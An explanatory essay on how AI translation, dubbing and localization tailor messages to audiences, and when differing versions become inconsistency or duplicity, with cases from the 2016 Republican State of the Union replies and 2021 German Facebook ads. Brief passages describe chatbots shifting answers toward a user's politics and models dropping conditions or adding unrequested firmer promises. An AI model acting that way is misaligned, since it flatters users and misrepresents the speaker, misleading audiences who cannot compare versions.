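# AI messages tailored to each audience, and the risk of telling groups different things

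## What it means to adapt a message to an audience

Adapting a message to an audience means changing it to suit the people who will receive it. The change may affect a single pronoun or what the message promises. People have always made such changes by hand, and AI systems now make them for many groups at once when they translate a speech, dub a video or rewrite an announcement. Even a single sentence can be difficult to adapt. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, had one of Google's Gemma language models translate "I am glad that you agree" into French twice. Without further guidance, the model produced "Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord", which is correct but a little stiff and uses *vous*, the polite word for "you". The researchers then asked for a casual, sarcastic chat message between two female friends, and the model produced "Ah, super que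 tu sois d'accord, finalement."

The second sentence suits a friend far better. It also ends in *finalement*, roughly "in the end", which hints that the friend took some persuading. The English has no such hint, so the friend could take offense at a word the speaker never wrote. However, the dataset that supplied the English sentence labels it as sarcastic, and the first French sentence keeps none of the sarcasm. A reader who had only the English words would call the first translation more accurate, but someone who knew the situation might well choose the second.

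The source message is what the speaker originally said or wrote. Each audience receives a version of it, and an adaptation is any change made to suit that audience, whether in tone, examples or content. Fidelity is how far a version keeps both the source message's meaning and the speaker's intent. A version can keep one without the other, even when the source message is a six-word sentence.

### Adjusting to listeners

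Sociolinguists use the term "audience design" for speakers' everyday habit of shifting their style mainly in response to who is listening. Herbert Clark and Gregory Murphy proposed the idea in 1982, and Allan Bell elaborated it in 1984, drawing on his research on radio newsreaders in New Zealand. Two stations there shared a studio and some newsreaders, but National Radio drew a better-off audience and the other station drew a broader local one. Bell found that the shared newsreaders pronounced certain sounds, including the *t* after a vowel, differently for the two audiences. Because the people, the task and the news topics were the same, he considered the audience the most plausible cause.

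Listeners to the two stations heard the same news with some consonants pronounced differently. Most adjustment similarly leaves the content unchanged, and often it would be a mistake not to adjust. If a doctor described a scan to a patient in the words she uses with a radiologist, the description would be accurate but wouldn't help the patient. Harvey Sacks, lecturing in the 1960s, called this kind of adjustment recipient design. The speaker guesses what the listener will understand and chooses words accordingly. If the listener signals that the guess was wrong, the speaker tries again.

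Bell also sorted listeners by their standing in the conversation. Besides the person addressed, there may be others the speaker acknowledges, overhearers the speaker merely knows about, and eavesdroppers the speaker does not notice. The more fully speakers recognize a listener, the more they adjust to that listener. This affects honesty as well as style, because a person who knows that others can hear has a reason not to tell one listener something that would astonish another. Speakers also compose each version themselves and can usually remember what they said. Face-to-face conversation therefore has built-in checks on how speakers adapt their messages, and AI tools can remove most of them.

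### From one best translation to a written brief

For a long time, machine translation systems did not adapt their output to the audience. Developers trained them on pairs of matching texts and scored the output against a single "correct" reference translation. Merx and colleagues write this kind of translation as *t*₀ = *f*(*s*), where *s* is the source text and *t*₀ the translation. A surgeon and a schoolchild who enter the same sentence therefore get the same result.

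Researchers later let users attach a label to the source text, such as formal or informal, masculine or feminine, simple or complex, and the system would translate accordingly. A large language model accepts an instruction *c* in ordinary prose, so the translation is *t* = *f*(*s*, *c*), where *s* is the source text. The instruction may describe the readers, the tone, the setting or the purpose, and it doesn't have to name a category. A user can write that the message is for a stranger of the same age and leave the model to work out whether the language calls for the polite form. An instruction can also settle what the source text means. A translator has to know, for example, whether "Excuse me" is an apology, a request to get past or a protest.

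Skopos theory, a school of translation studies that predates this technology, holds that a translation is adequate if it serves its intended function. In 2025 Marine Carpuat and colleagues asked machine translation researchers to adopt a similar standard, judging a translation by its faithfulness to its purpose as well as its source. That standard is plainly right for "Excuse me", but it is harder to accept for a campaign pledge, whose purpose may be to win votes, because a translation could serve that purpose by making the pledge sound slightly better. Merx and colleagues acknowledge that people could use instructed translation for persuasion or impersonation, but reply that any system with a controllable style carries the same risk. They also found that instructions make translations fit their stated audience better in nearly all of the 50-odd languages they tried.

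A model given no instruction about style still doesn't produce a neutral version. French has no neutral "you", for example, so the Gemma model had to choose a form even without an instruction. Merx and colleagues suspect that models fall back on the written style that dominates their training text. A speaker who asks for no adaptation therefore gets the model's default, which may also be wrong for the audience.

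Localization goes further than translation by changing references, conventions and register to suit a place or culture. A safety leaflet that tells Americans to dial 911 should tell Germans to dial 112, because a translation that kept the original number would defeat the leaflet's purpose.

### Dubbing and live speech

AI dubbing gives a video a translated soundtrack without a human translator or voice actor. In *Explaining auto dubbing*, Rijo (2026) traces the usual method to a system that Amazon researchers described in January 2020. Software first transcribes the speech, then translates it into sentences that take about as long to say as the originals, a constraint that written translation does not have. A speech synthesizer voices the translation, lengthening or shortening each utterance to fit the time available. Finally, the software mixes the new voice with the original background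 sound. Some systems also redraw the speaker's mouth to match.

Mistakes early in this chain carry through to the end. If a creator sets the wrong language for a YouTube video, the dubs are mistranslated. The time limit may cause errors that are harder to notice. When a translation runs too long, it has to be shortened, and a qualifying clause such as "in most cases" or "if funding allows" is easy to cut. Dubbed voices are also becoming more convincing. As late as April 2025, YouTube's guidance warned that dubs did not convey the tone and emotion of the original, but a feature called Expressive Speech now carries over pitch, intonation and energy in eight languages. Meta's dubbing tool for Facebook and Instagram clones the creator's own voice, so an audience that recognizes the voice has good reason to attribute the words to the creator.

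Newer systems use fewer steps. Faisal (2026), in *DeepL Unveils Aure v2, Its Fastest Voice AI Translator Yet*, likens the older method to a relay race in which every handoff adds delay and a chance of losing meaning. Aure v2, which the German translation company DeepL released on November 26, 2026, turns speech directly into speech with one model. In DeepL's tests, it had half the median delay of its predecessor and made 32% fewer errors between English and Japanese than Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. But EconoTimes' *DeepL Launches Aure v2, Says Median Translation Delay Fell 50%* (2026) points out that DeepL did not define an error. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a softened demand or a lost condition would count as one, and DeepL is selling the product for negotiations, where such errors cost money. The older method also produced a transcript and a translated text that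 somebody could read afterwards, while a direct system does not have to produce either.

These tools are now in ordinary use. YouTube opened dubbing to all creators in February 2026, in 27 languages. *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing*, from YouTube, reported that more than 6 million people a day watched at least ten minutes of dubbed content in December 2025, and by May YouTube (2026) was referring to millions of channels. In September the company announced real-time dubbing of live streams, according to Qureshi (2026) in *Made On YouTube 2026 Event Unveils Major AI Upgrades*. Google (2026) extended speech translation in Google Meet to 63 languages in October. The successor model, Gemini 4 Live Translate, began rolling out to Meet and Google Translate on December 2, as McNeal (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*. The wait for a translation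 in Meet is now under two seconds, according to ケータイ Watch's *Google Meetの翻訳も「Gemini 4 Live Translate」へ、待機時間が2秒未満に短縮* (2026).

### Four layers of change

Suppose a company tells its staff, "We will keep the plant open until 2030 if orders hold up." This message has four layers that an adaptation can change.

The outermost layer is wording and tone. "The plant's staying open till 2030, as long as the orders keep coming" is chattier than the source message but says the same thing. The second layer is examples and references, which localization usually adapts. A version for the Japanese parent company might compare the plant with one in Osaka that the readers know. The third layer is emphasis and selection, meaning what comes first, what gets the most room and what is left out. Investors might get a version that opens with the state of the order book, and the town council one that opens with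 the date. The innermost layer is commitments, meaning the claims, promises or positions that others can later hold the speaker to. If the council's version omits "if orders hold up", the company has made the town a promise that it did not make to its staff, even though every remaining word comes from the source message.

The layers overlap, as an early ChatGPT experiment shows. The GDELT Project's *Generative AI*, an undated blog post from a group that monitors the world's news, describes asking for English translations of a short Spanish text on heart attacks, written for medical professionals, for a series of audiences. The Twitter version was the plain translation with hashtags added at the end. The version for third-graders replaced "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" and explained the blocked blood vessel in simple words. It kept the advice to diagnose quickly but dropped the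 word "early" from the sentence about treatment. The version for kindergartners dropped all the urgency and any mention of dying heart muscle. It also replaced the claim that prompt treatment improves patients' outcomes, which is a statement about odds, with a description of doctors giving medicine "to make the heart feel better and help the person get better".

Leaving out the urgency is kind and sensible in a text for a five-year-old, but dangerous in one for an adult with chest pains and little English, because knowing it is urgent could save their life. Counting the changed words would not show whether an omission was good judgment or a serious failure.

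The GDELT post instead criticized the kindergarten text for keeping the words "ECG" and "biomarkers", and concluded that language models lack the understanding that real tailoring requires. That conclusion now looks wrong. Merx and colleagues got a child-friendly fairy-tale opening in Javanese from a model far smaller than today's best.

Simplification needs particular scrutiny because hedges tend to be the first words cut. For example, "we intend to" easily becomes "we'll", so an editor who asked only for a friendlier tone may also get a firmer promise.

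### Who causes the change

A change in a version can come from three sources. The speaker may ask for it. An intermediary who runs the tool, such as a platform, a translation agency or a campaign's digital staff, may ask for it or leave on a setting that causes it. The model may also introduce a change that nobody asked for. In the formula *t* = *f*(*s*, *c*), *s* comes from the speaker, *c* comes from the speaker or the intermediary, and *f* is the model.

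In practice the three mix, as in the French message to a friend. The dataset supplied a note about two friends and sarcasm, a second Google model drafted the instruction from that note, a human annotator revised it, and the Gemma model then produced *finalement*. Merx and colleagues also tested a setup where the translating model reads the surrounding paragraph, writes its own instruction and then follows it. There the model supplies *c* as well as *f*, and a speaker who never sees the instruction will not know which audience the model was writing for.

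On the big platforms, the company's choices largely determine whether a creator's videos are dubbed. YouTube turns dubbing on by default for eligible creators, who can turn it off, hold dubs back for review or delete individual languages. A creator who has never opened the setting may therefore have videos dubbed into Hindi without having decided to. Meta requires creators to opt in and labels the dubbed videos.

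Chatbots are a separate case because the model is also the speaker. When a chatbot shifts its answer toward the politics a user has revealed, there is no source message to check it against, so one can only compare the answers it gives different people.

Who is to blame for contradictory messages, and how to prevent them, depends on how the contradiction arose. A candidate who orders two incompatible promises intends to deceive someone. A platform whose dubbing drops a condition may not have intended to deceive anyone, though it did choose to publish without a check. If the model adds the conflicting promise unprompted, telling the candidate to be honest will not help. The model's developer has to change it, or someone has to catch the promise before the message goes out.

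### Why scale matters

Politicians tailored their speeches and translators subtly altered their texts long before computers, but software has made this kind of work faster and cheaper. When Google's internal incubator released a forerunner of YouTube's dubbing tool in 2022, its founders wrote that dubbing had until then taken weeks and a large budget, and that their tool cut the time to minutes. Google now translates more than a trillion words a month across its products, according to its *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*.

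When versions of a message are easy to produce, they become numerous. YouTube can dub an English video into 20 languages, which makes 21 versions with the original and 210 possible pairs to compare. Each viewer normally hears only one soundtrack and has no reason to hear the others. YouTube picks the default language from a viewer's watch history, and Corbett (2026), in *Here's Why You Might Be Hearing AI Voice-Overs On YouTube*, warns that people may be listening to an AI voice-over without realizing it. Separate soundtracks largely remove Bell's overhearers, who give a speaker reason to be consistent.

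The speaker can't check the translation either. YouTube lets creators review every dubbed track before it appears, but a creator who doesn't speak Indonesian can't judge an Indonesian dub. Live meetings have no review stage, and two seconds would be too short for one. The other party may accept an offer before the speaker can find out how it was translated.

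## When different versions become contradiction or deceit

Translators argued about how far they may change a text for its readers long before software made such changes. Their clients often can't read the translation, like the creator who can't judge an Indonesian dub, so translation theorists had to ask what a translator owes people who can't check the work.

### Equivalent effect

In *Principles of Correspondence*, Nida (1964) distinguishes formal equivalence, which tries to keep what a text contains, from dynamic equivalence, which tries to give new readers the same relationship to the message that the original readers had. One of his examples is Paul's instruction to the Romans to greet one another with a "holy kiss". A translator who wants formal equivalence keeps the kiss and adds a footnote explaining that this was a customary greeting. J. B. Phillips, who wanted his New Testament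 to sound natural in modern English, wrote "give one another a hearty handshake all around".

Nida also mentions people who don't know snow and call anything very white "white as egret feathers". Those readers lose nothing when feathers replace snow, because the phrase only conveys whiteness. The handshake is a riskier substitution, since a reader could come to believe that the first Christians in Rome shook hands.

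Nida assumed that a translator's purposes are normally compatible with the author's, but he noted exceptions. A San Blas storyteller, he wrote, only wants to amuse his audience, while an ethnographer may translate the same story to show readers something about the San Blas personality. This does the storyteller little harm, but an interpreter with a separate purpose could do a negotiator a great deal of harm.

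Equal effect is also hard to establish. House's *Translation Quality Assessment* (2001) objects that nobody has managed to measure whether two groups of readers respond equally to two texts, and that attempts to do so largely ignore the original. Merx and colleagues' adaptedness score avoids the problem by measuring how well a translation fits a written instruction rather than how readers react.

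### Purpose as the highest rule

Skopos theory does not require equal effect, because its highest rule is that a translation depends on its purpose (*skopos* in Greek). Reiß and Vermeer set out this rule in *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action* (2014, first published in German in 1984), and add that the purpose depends on the recipients. A translator who wants to present the first chapter of Genesis as a magical text should reproduce the sound of the words as closely as possible, but the meaning matters more if the purpose is to inform. Reiß and Vermeer conclude that no text has a single correct translation, and they accept that in translation "the end justifies the means".

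Neither formula includes the source text. Reiß and Vermeer do ask for the translation to be coherent with the source as the translator understands it, but it matters more to them that the translation makes sense to its own readers. The translation's purpose decides what kind of coherence is needed.

That ranking leaves room for betrayal. Suppose the company that told its staff "We will keep the plant open until 2030 if orders hold up" asks a translator for a Portuguese version that will calm some of the townspeople. The translator leaves out "if orders hold up". The result reads well and calms people down, so it serves its purpose. Reiß and Vermeer count a translation as provisionally successful as long as nobody protests, and point out that readers don't normally compare a translation with its source. The townspeople therefore have no reason to protest.

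Reiß and Vermeer add that purposes must be justifiable and that an author's protest counts as well as a reader's. But calming a worried town is a reasonable purpose, and a manager who doesn't read Portuguese won't notice the missing words, so won't protest.

### Loyalty to both sides

In *Function plus Loyalty*, Nord (2007) accepts that people could read the purpose rule as permission for clients to manipulate a text however they like. She quotes Anthony Pym's complaint that the theory produces "mercenary experts" who will fight for any purpose that pays. Nord belongs to the same school as Reiß and Vermeer, whose book she later translated into English. She keeps the purpose rule but limits it with loyalty, a principle she introduced in 1989.

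Nord uses "fidelity" for a similarity between two texts and "loyalty" for a responsibility toward people who expect not to be betrayed. The translator owes loyalty to the author, the client and the readers. A translator must not turn the author's intentions into their opposite. Readers have expectations about what a translation is, and a translator who departs from those expectations must tell them and explain why.

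In the Portuguese example, if the manager meant the condition seriously, dropping it betrays the manager. If the manager secretly wanted it gone, loyalty to the manager is no longer a reason to keep it, but readers still believe they are getting what the company said. The translator then has to put the condition back, tell readers about the change or turn the job down. Nord doesn't rank the parties, so her principle won't settle every conflict between them. But under it, the translator can't treat the client's purpose as the only one that counts.

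Loyalty can also require departing from the literal words. Paul told the Corinthians to flee *porneia*, which most German Bibles translate as *Unzucht*, an obsolete legal term for punishable sexual practices. Nord argues that modern German readers assume they don't do such things and feel no need to change, which is the opposite of what Paul intended. In their 1999 New Testament, she and the theologian Klaus Berger used the modern word *Sex* in several of these passages. One reviewer called the modernization completely idiotic. Nord replied that the preface had explained the method, so nobody was misled about what they were reading. In *Manipulation and Loyalty in Functional Translation*, she argues that translators who aim for equivalence also need the loyalty principle.

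A translation model that follows a user's instruction carries out the client's purpose. The formula *t* = *f*(*s*, *c*) has no term for what readers expect, so the model takes those expectations into account only if the user includes them in the instruction or the developer has trained the model to respect them.

### Overt and covert translation

House distinguishes overt from covert translation. Readers of an overt translation can tell that they are reading a translation of a message addressed to other people, as when they read subtitles under a foreign president's speech. A covert translation, such as a well-translated appliance manual, works like an original in its new setting. The translator may apply what House calls a cultural filter, adjusting the text to local habits such as how directly people make requests. House calls covert translation "more deceptive" than overt translation because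 readers get no glimpse of the original setting and the text may have moved a long way from it.

A dub in a creator's cloned voice is about as covert as a translation can be, since viewers could easily take it for the original. Meta's label on dubbed videos makes the translation a little more overt, and a button that plays the original soundtrack would do more. Covert translation does little harm when the content is a joke or a greeting. There is a good case for translating commitments overtly, because someone who relies on a promise needs to know that they received a translation and not the exact words of the person who made it.

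House also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the meaning. A translator should assume that two cultures are compatible on a given point unless research, rather than intuition, shows that they differ. When a translator filters a text arbitrarily, House no longer calls the result a translation. Her rule would exclude much automatic localization, where a model may soften a refusal for Japanese readers because softening seems Japanese.

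### What interpreters must do

Interpreters work under stricter rules than translators, and courts have some of the strictest. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters* requires interpreters to preserve the level of language, to correct any mistake they discover during the proceeding, and not to alter, omit, add or explain anything. Nevada Courts (2025) also expect interpreters to keep the meaning, tone, style and register of the original. A model that made a witness sound friendlier would break these rules even if it got every fact right.

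In the United States, the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care has drafted a revision of its code for medical interpreters. One part of the draft, *Prompts and Examples*, asks interpreters to pass on remarks that seem rude or irrelevant as well as the medical facts, because small talk builds rapport.

NCIHC's approach to impartiality has shifted. Under its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters* (2005), interpreters must not reveal their feelings through words, tone or body language, and should avoid working for family or close friends. The draft of its *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care* includes a principle of equitable practice but no separate principle of impartiality. NCIHC's *Equitable Practice* still calls for fair and unbiased treatment, but describes equity as fitting responses to each participant's needs. That gives an interpreter more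 freedom to help a confused patient, but also makes it easier to favor one side without noticing.

Members of the British Institute of Translation and Interpreting adopted a *Code of Professional Conduct* in October 2025 under which a translation must meet the client's needs without materially altering or omitting any of the meaning. How strict this rule is depends on the word "materially". Viezzi, in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, calls interpreters' rules on accuracy "inherently fuzzy", which seems fair. Two careful translators could disagree about whether "we'll" materially alters "we intend to".

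Most people who use machine translation have never read such a code. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher et al., 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97% of users are not professional translators. It also cites a survey in which a third of 2,520 British public service workers had used machine translation at work. Professional translators ask for a brief that describes the purpose and the readers, but other users may not realize that a translation needs one.

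Carpuat and colleagues want researchers to judge translations by their fitness for purpose, but they also describe competing schools of translation ethics. Some scholars require strict accuracy in all circumstances. Others tell the translator to follow the client's instructions even if that changes the source text, or to refuse work that would entrench an injustice. Carpuat and colleagues argue that the right choice among these depends on the text and the situation.

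Fitness for purpose is a good standard when everyone involved has the same purpose. A hospital and its patient both want the patient to understand the discharge instructions, so the right translation is the one that best helps the patient understand them. With a sales pitch or a campaign pledge, the standard leaves open whose purpose the translation should serve. Fluency makes the problem worse, because Carpuat and colleagues report that awkward wording lowers people's trust in a translation more than errors of meaning do, even though errors of meaning can mislead them more.

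All these standards concern how a translation relates to its source. An interpreter who accurately conveys two incompatible promises to two audiences breaks none of them, because the speaker made both promises. Catching the contradiction requires comparing the versions with each other.

### A test for duplicity

Four questions separate ordinary adaptation from double-dealing.

Different versions of a message are consistent if there is a realistic course of events in which every claim in them is true and the speaker keeps every promise. Checking the versions two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose a mayor with $10 million to spend promises $4 million to each of three neighborhoods. The mayor can afford any two of these promises, which total $8 million, but not all three, which total $12 million.

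The two announcements about the plant, "We will keep the plant open" and "We will keep the plant open if orders hold up," don't contradict each other, because keeping the plant open would honor both. But one group heard a firm promise and the other a conditional one, which is clearly a problem, so checking for contradictions is not enough.

Every version leaves something out, so an omission alone isn't evidence of deceit. An omission matters when it leaves a typical member of the audience with a false belief that affects a decision, and including the missing words would have prevented that belief. For example, if a company tells a town it will provide work until 2030 but doesn't say that this depends on its orders, a family might buy a house there because they think the jobs are guaranteed. Leaving urgency out of an explanation of heart attacks for a five-year-old is different, because the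 child won't be deciding whether to call an ambulance.

*Does the speaker rely on the groups not comparing notes?* The test is whether the plan would still work if the audiences exchanged messages. A teacher who explains a lesson differently to two classes loses nothing when the pupils talk at lunch, but the mayor would lose a great deal if the three neighborhoods met. Relying on separation counts against a speaker only when it hides a conflict between the messages or protects a false belief. A hospital that tells a patient her diagnosis and tells her employer only that she is on sick leave needs to keep the two messages apart, but the employer knows that the hospital is withholding medical details.

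One test is whether the speaker would own every version in front of all the audiences, which means admitting to having said it and standing by it as true. In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test for political conduct. He considered an action that affects other people's rights unjust if revealing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. A cardiologist might be embarrassed if colleagues heard her tell children that medicine makes the heart feel better, but she could still own the sentence. The test's weakness is that it depends on shame, and some politicians would cheerfully own two opposite promises even though they conflict.

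Tailored messages can fail in two separate ways, through inconsistency and through duplicity. A reader can establish inconsistency from the texts and the relevant facts, without knowing what anyone was thinking. Duplicity also requires intent, meaning that the speaker knows the versions conflict, or that one of them creates a false belief, and relies on the people affected not finding out.

Many AI mistakes produce inconsistency without duplicity, as when a creator's Indonesian dub unintentionally drops a condition. Once a viewer points out the error, the creator is like a court interpreter who discovers a mistake, and leaving the dub online for the extra sales would be duplicitous. A platform that knows its software often drops conditions and publishes the dubs unchecked is at least reckless. People disagree about whether a language model can intend anything, but an auditor can still establish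 that a chatbot told two users incompatible things and ask what its developer knew.

### Five ways of addressing two groups

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers $5 to enter the center, and a candidate for mayor discusses the plan with different groups.

| Kind of difference | One audience | Another audience |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler explanation | "Vehicles entering the central zone between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays will incur a $5 charge." | "If you drive into the center in the daytime, Monday to Friday, you pay $5." |
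| Different emphasis | Bus passengers: "The charge will pay for 40 new buses." | Shopkeepers: "The charge will cut the traffic outside your shop." |
| Deliberate ambiguity | Drivers: "After a year, we will do what is right for the city." | Clean-air campaigners: the same sentence |
| Coded appeal | Most residents: "We will protect the character of our older neighborhoods." | Residents who oppose newcomers: the same sentence, which they take as a promise to keep others out |
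| Opposite promises | Drivers: "I will scrap the charge." | Clean-air campaigners: "I will keep the charge." |

The simpler explanation is honest, but "daytime" is ambiguous. It may still be dark at 7:15 on a January morning, and a driver who wouldn't call that "daytime" could be fined. The candidate didn't intend this and would gladly correct it. Keeping the hours and simplifying everything else would fix the problem.

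Talking about buses to bus passengers and traffic to shopkeepers also passes, provided both claims are true. It would fail if the plan charged shopkeepers $5 a day for each delivery van, because a shopkeeper who read only about quieter streets might support the plan without realizing they would have to pay. Emphasis most easily becomes deception when the candidate leaves out a drawback for the group being addressed.

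Everyone receives the same ambiguous sentence, so comparing versions would reveal nothing. Drivers take it to mean that the charge may end, and campaigners take it to mean that the charge may grow. If the candidate hasn't decided, the honest course is to say so. If the candidate has decided and chose the words so that each group would hear what it wanted, the candidate is deceiving them with the same message and relying on them not to compare interpretations. Vagueness can also be innocent, as when two governments knowingly sign a loosely worded sentence because they can't yet agree on a more precise one.

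Translation can turn ambiguity into contradiction. The opening of John's Gospel can mean either that the darkness did not understand the light or that it did not overcome it. Nord and Berger chose the second, more confident reading and wrote that the darkness did not swallow the light. Nord argues that lay readers can't choose between interpretations, so loyalty requires the translator to choose for them and disclose the choice, for example in a footnote. That is sensible for scripture, but choosing one reading of the candidate's sentence would create a commitment that the candidate had avoided. A model translating the sentence into 20 languages might choose one meaning in Spanish and the other in Polish without disclosing either choice.

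A coded appeal is a phrase with a second meaning that only part of the audience recognizes. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Many evangelical Christians would have recognized the words from a hymn, while other listeners heard only a compliment. That example is fairly harmless, since Bush could have explained the reference to anybody. The candidate who speaks of neighborhood character may be unable to do so. If asked in public whether the phrase means keeping newcomers out, the candidate would deny it and hope the intended listeners didn't believe the denial. Speakers must therefore be willing to acknowledge to everybody both their words and the meaning each group was supposed to take from them.

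A speaker who uses AI could send a coded appeal by accident. A model asked to tailor a speech to a particular group may pick phrases common in that group's writing, including some with meanings the speaker doesn't know.

A candidate who makes opposite promises to two groups can't keep both. Each group believes something false about the candidate's position, and the plan fails if the groups compare what they were told. The only good excuse is a change of mind between the two speeches. Even then, a candidate who doesn't tell the drivers is relying on a promise the candidate no longer intends to keep.

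### The case for tailoring

People who defend tailoring can argue that no single version suits everybody. Nida distinguished four levels of ability to understand a text (children, newly literate adults, average literate adults and specialists) and held that a translation for children can't be the same as one for specialists. A single official version therefore shuts some readers out. An announcement in formal English, for example, is itself tailored to people who read formal English comfortably. The NCIHC draft similarly contrasts treating everyone the same with responding to what each person needs.

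Voters also have limited attention. A farmer may ignore a 60-page manifesto but read a page about water rights, and will know more about the election as a result. Sending the farmer that page can be a form of respect, because it treats them as someone with their own reasons. A candidate who gave everyone the same speech would be no more honest, and might be less useful to voters.

This is a strong defense of adapting language, examples and emphasis, but a weaker defense of leaving things out, since bad news can be relevant too. If water rights matter to the farmer, so does the candidate's plan to charge for water, and a candidate who appeals to relevance has to mention it. The inclusion argument also requires a simplified version to keep the drawbacks, because dropping them gives people with less education a worse basis for deciding than everyone else has.

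Tailored messages raise a further problem in elections because everyone votes on the same candidate. Farmers will also live under whatever the candidate promised city voters, if elected, so respecting them as citizens means letting them see those promises. A customer who receives an advertisement for school supplies has no similar need to see the one for garden furniture.

A message can address a group's real concerns and still be sent in bad faith. *Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025) describes the "Do So!" campaign that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica orchestrated in Trinidad and Tobago in 2010. The campaign criticized the political system itself and discouraged young people from taking part. Cambridge Analytica claims that the campaign lowered turnout among young Black people enough to swing the election. Eldar and Hidir note that nobody found that it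 relied on fake news, and that its audience already doubted the value of electoral politics.

Eldar and Hidir also built a model of how honest content can have this effect. Voters in the model learn about their own preferences by reacting to political content, and they vote only if they prefer one candidate strongly enough to justify the effort. In a worked example with two voters, seeing content makes either voter about 1% less likely, on average, to vote for the candidate they already lean toward. A candidate therefore gains by showing it only to the opponent's supporter. The candidate says nothing false and makes no conflicting commitments, but would still struggle to tell that voter why they were shown the content.

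### Misleading people with true statements

A selection of true statements misleads people who wrongly take it for a fair sample. Suppose a budget raises a family's property tax by $300 a year, cuts its bus fares by $120 and cuts its childcare bill by $80. A message to parents reads, "You will save $120 on bus fares and $80 on childcare." A fact-checker who examined each figure separately would find no error, but a parent who added them up would expect to be $200 a year better off and would actually be $100 worse off.

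The false belief comes from an expectation that normally serves people well. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give as much information as the conversation requires. When someone lists a budget's effects on a family, the family reasonably assumes that the list includes the large ones. If the speaker leaves out a tax increase, the family believes there is none, and the speaker benefits from that belief without having stated it.

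Listeners can protect themselves if they know how the speaker chose the facts. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that a candidate will raise her taxes. She knows that candidates who don't plan an increase say so in 80% of their messages to voters like her, while those who do plan one never mention taxes. If she receives a message that doesn't mention taxes, the probability of an increase rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. A voter who doesn't know how candidates choose what to mention, and so treats the silence as an accident, stays at 50% and is misled by the same true message.

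People who receive a microtargeted message seldom know what the sender knew about them or what other people received, whereas listeners at a public speech can guess what the speaker wanted the crowd to hear. Eldar and Hidir summarize a 2024 model by Titova in which a candidate who privately sends voters true, verifiable messages can attract left and right at once, and so win an election that they could not have won with public messages.

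Comparing the messages can reveal what each one leaves out. Students might hear about cheaper buses, parents about childcare and shopkeepers about free parking, while nobody hears about the property tax that would pay for them. Each promise seems inexpensive on its own, but someone who read all three messages would see no source of money and would ask how the benefits were being funded.

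## Documented cases of different messages to different groups

In January 2016 the Republican Party gave two responses to President Obama's final State of the Union address. Nikki Haley, then governor of South Carolina, spoke in English, and Mario Díaz-Balart, a Cuban American congressman from Miami, spoke in Spanish. Patricia Mazzei, a reporter at the Miami Herald, compared the two responses the day they came out and called the Spanish one "decidedly softer" on immigration, according to *The Miami Herald Exposes How The GOP Tried To Sell Two Different SOTU Responses* (López, 2016), written for the liberal watchdog group Media Matters.

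### The Republican replies of 2016

Extracts in the Miami Herald's *In Spanish, Miami congressman portrays gentler GOP on immigration* show that the two passages on immigration differ mainly in the middle. Both begin by saying that nobody who works hard and obeys the law should feel unwelcome, and both end with America's "noblest legacies".

| Topic | Haley, in English | Díaz-Balart, in Spanish |
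|---|---|---|
| Borders | Protect them, and stop illegal immigration | Defend them |
| Refugees | Keep out those "whose intentions cannot be determined" | No mention |
| People already in the country illegally | No mention | Offer them a permanent, humane solution |
| Legal immigration | Welcome properly vetted immigrants of any race or religion | Modernize the visa system |

Any comparison across languages depends on a translation, and the Herald's was inconsistent. Díaz-Balart offers a "humane" solution in its story but a "human" one in the extract printed below the story.

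Lisa García Bedolla, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called the difference "a cynical attempt to pander to Spanish-speaking Latinos". She thought the party presumed they wouldn't find out what it had said in English. If Republicans really wanted reform, she argued, Haley could have taken Díaz-Balart's tone. Her remarks appear in Connecticut Public's *Latino Reaction Split On Republicans' Spanish Language Message*, a story by the NPR correspondent Adrian Florido. Luis Alvarado, a Republican strategist, told Florido that the softer tone was a smart way to reach Latinos whom Obama had disappointed, but this doesn't answer García Bedolla's criticism.

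Díaz-Balart gave the Herald a better answer: "They didn't ask me to do a translation, because that's not what I do." He said that a party with majorities in both houses of Congress was bound to contain different views, and that he had worked for years on immigration reform. He also praised Haley's remarks as "very sensitive".

A government can both tighten its borders and give legal status to people who already live there, and the Senate had passed a bill combining the two in 2013. But both speakers were replying for the party. According to the Herald, the two respondents agree on themes with the House speaker's office and trade drafts, so the people involved could see what each audience would miss. The party was badly divided over helping people "in the shadows", but neither passage mentioned this, and a viewer who heard only the Spanish reply could easily conclude that the party had settled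 on helping them.

Even so, the party gave both replies in public, so anyone who understood the two languages could compare them, and any differences were hard to hide. The replies are better described as misleading emphasis than as opposite promises.

The Herald reports that the English and Spanish versions of the Republican reply to the State of the Union were nearly identical until 2015. That year, Carlos Curbelo discussed immigration in the Spanish reply, while Joni Ernst did not use the word in the English one. In 2013, Marco Rubio had delivered the reply in both languages.

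### German parties on Facebook in 2021

In 2016, only language separated the two audiences. In Germany's 2021 federal election, parties could divide audiences much more finely, because Facebook's advertising system let them choose recipients by interests it had inferred from users' behavior. Facebook kept the details of this targeting secret.

The late-night comedy show *ZDF Magazin Royale* got around the secrecy by asking viewers in April 2021 to install Who Targets Me, a browser extension that logs the political ads a person sees and the targeting data behind them. Dark Reading's *Bundestag Bungle* (2023) reports that more than 17,000 people installed it and that it logged 2 million targeted ads. The show broadcast its findings on September 24, two days before the vote.

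In one pair of ads, the Free Democratic Party (FDP), a pro-business liberal party, told people with "green" interests that it was committed to "more climate protection" through a state limit on carbon dioxide. The other ad told frequent travelers that the party wanted no "state measures, restrictions on freedom or bans" in response to challenges such as climate change.

The ads appear to contradict each other, because a state limit on carbon dioxide is a state measure. They would be consistent if the FDP wanted to cap total emissions and let companies trade permits, and objected only to rules about how individuals live. But a frequent flyer who saw only the second ad would not expect a cap, which could make flights more expensive. How much the ads conflict also depends on their exact wording, and Dark Reading quotes short fragments that it translated with Google Translate.

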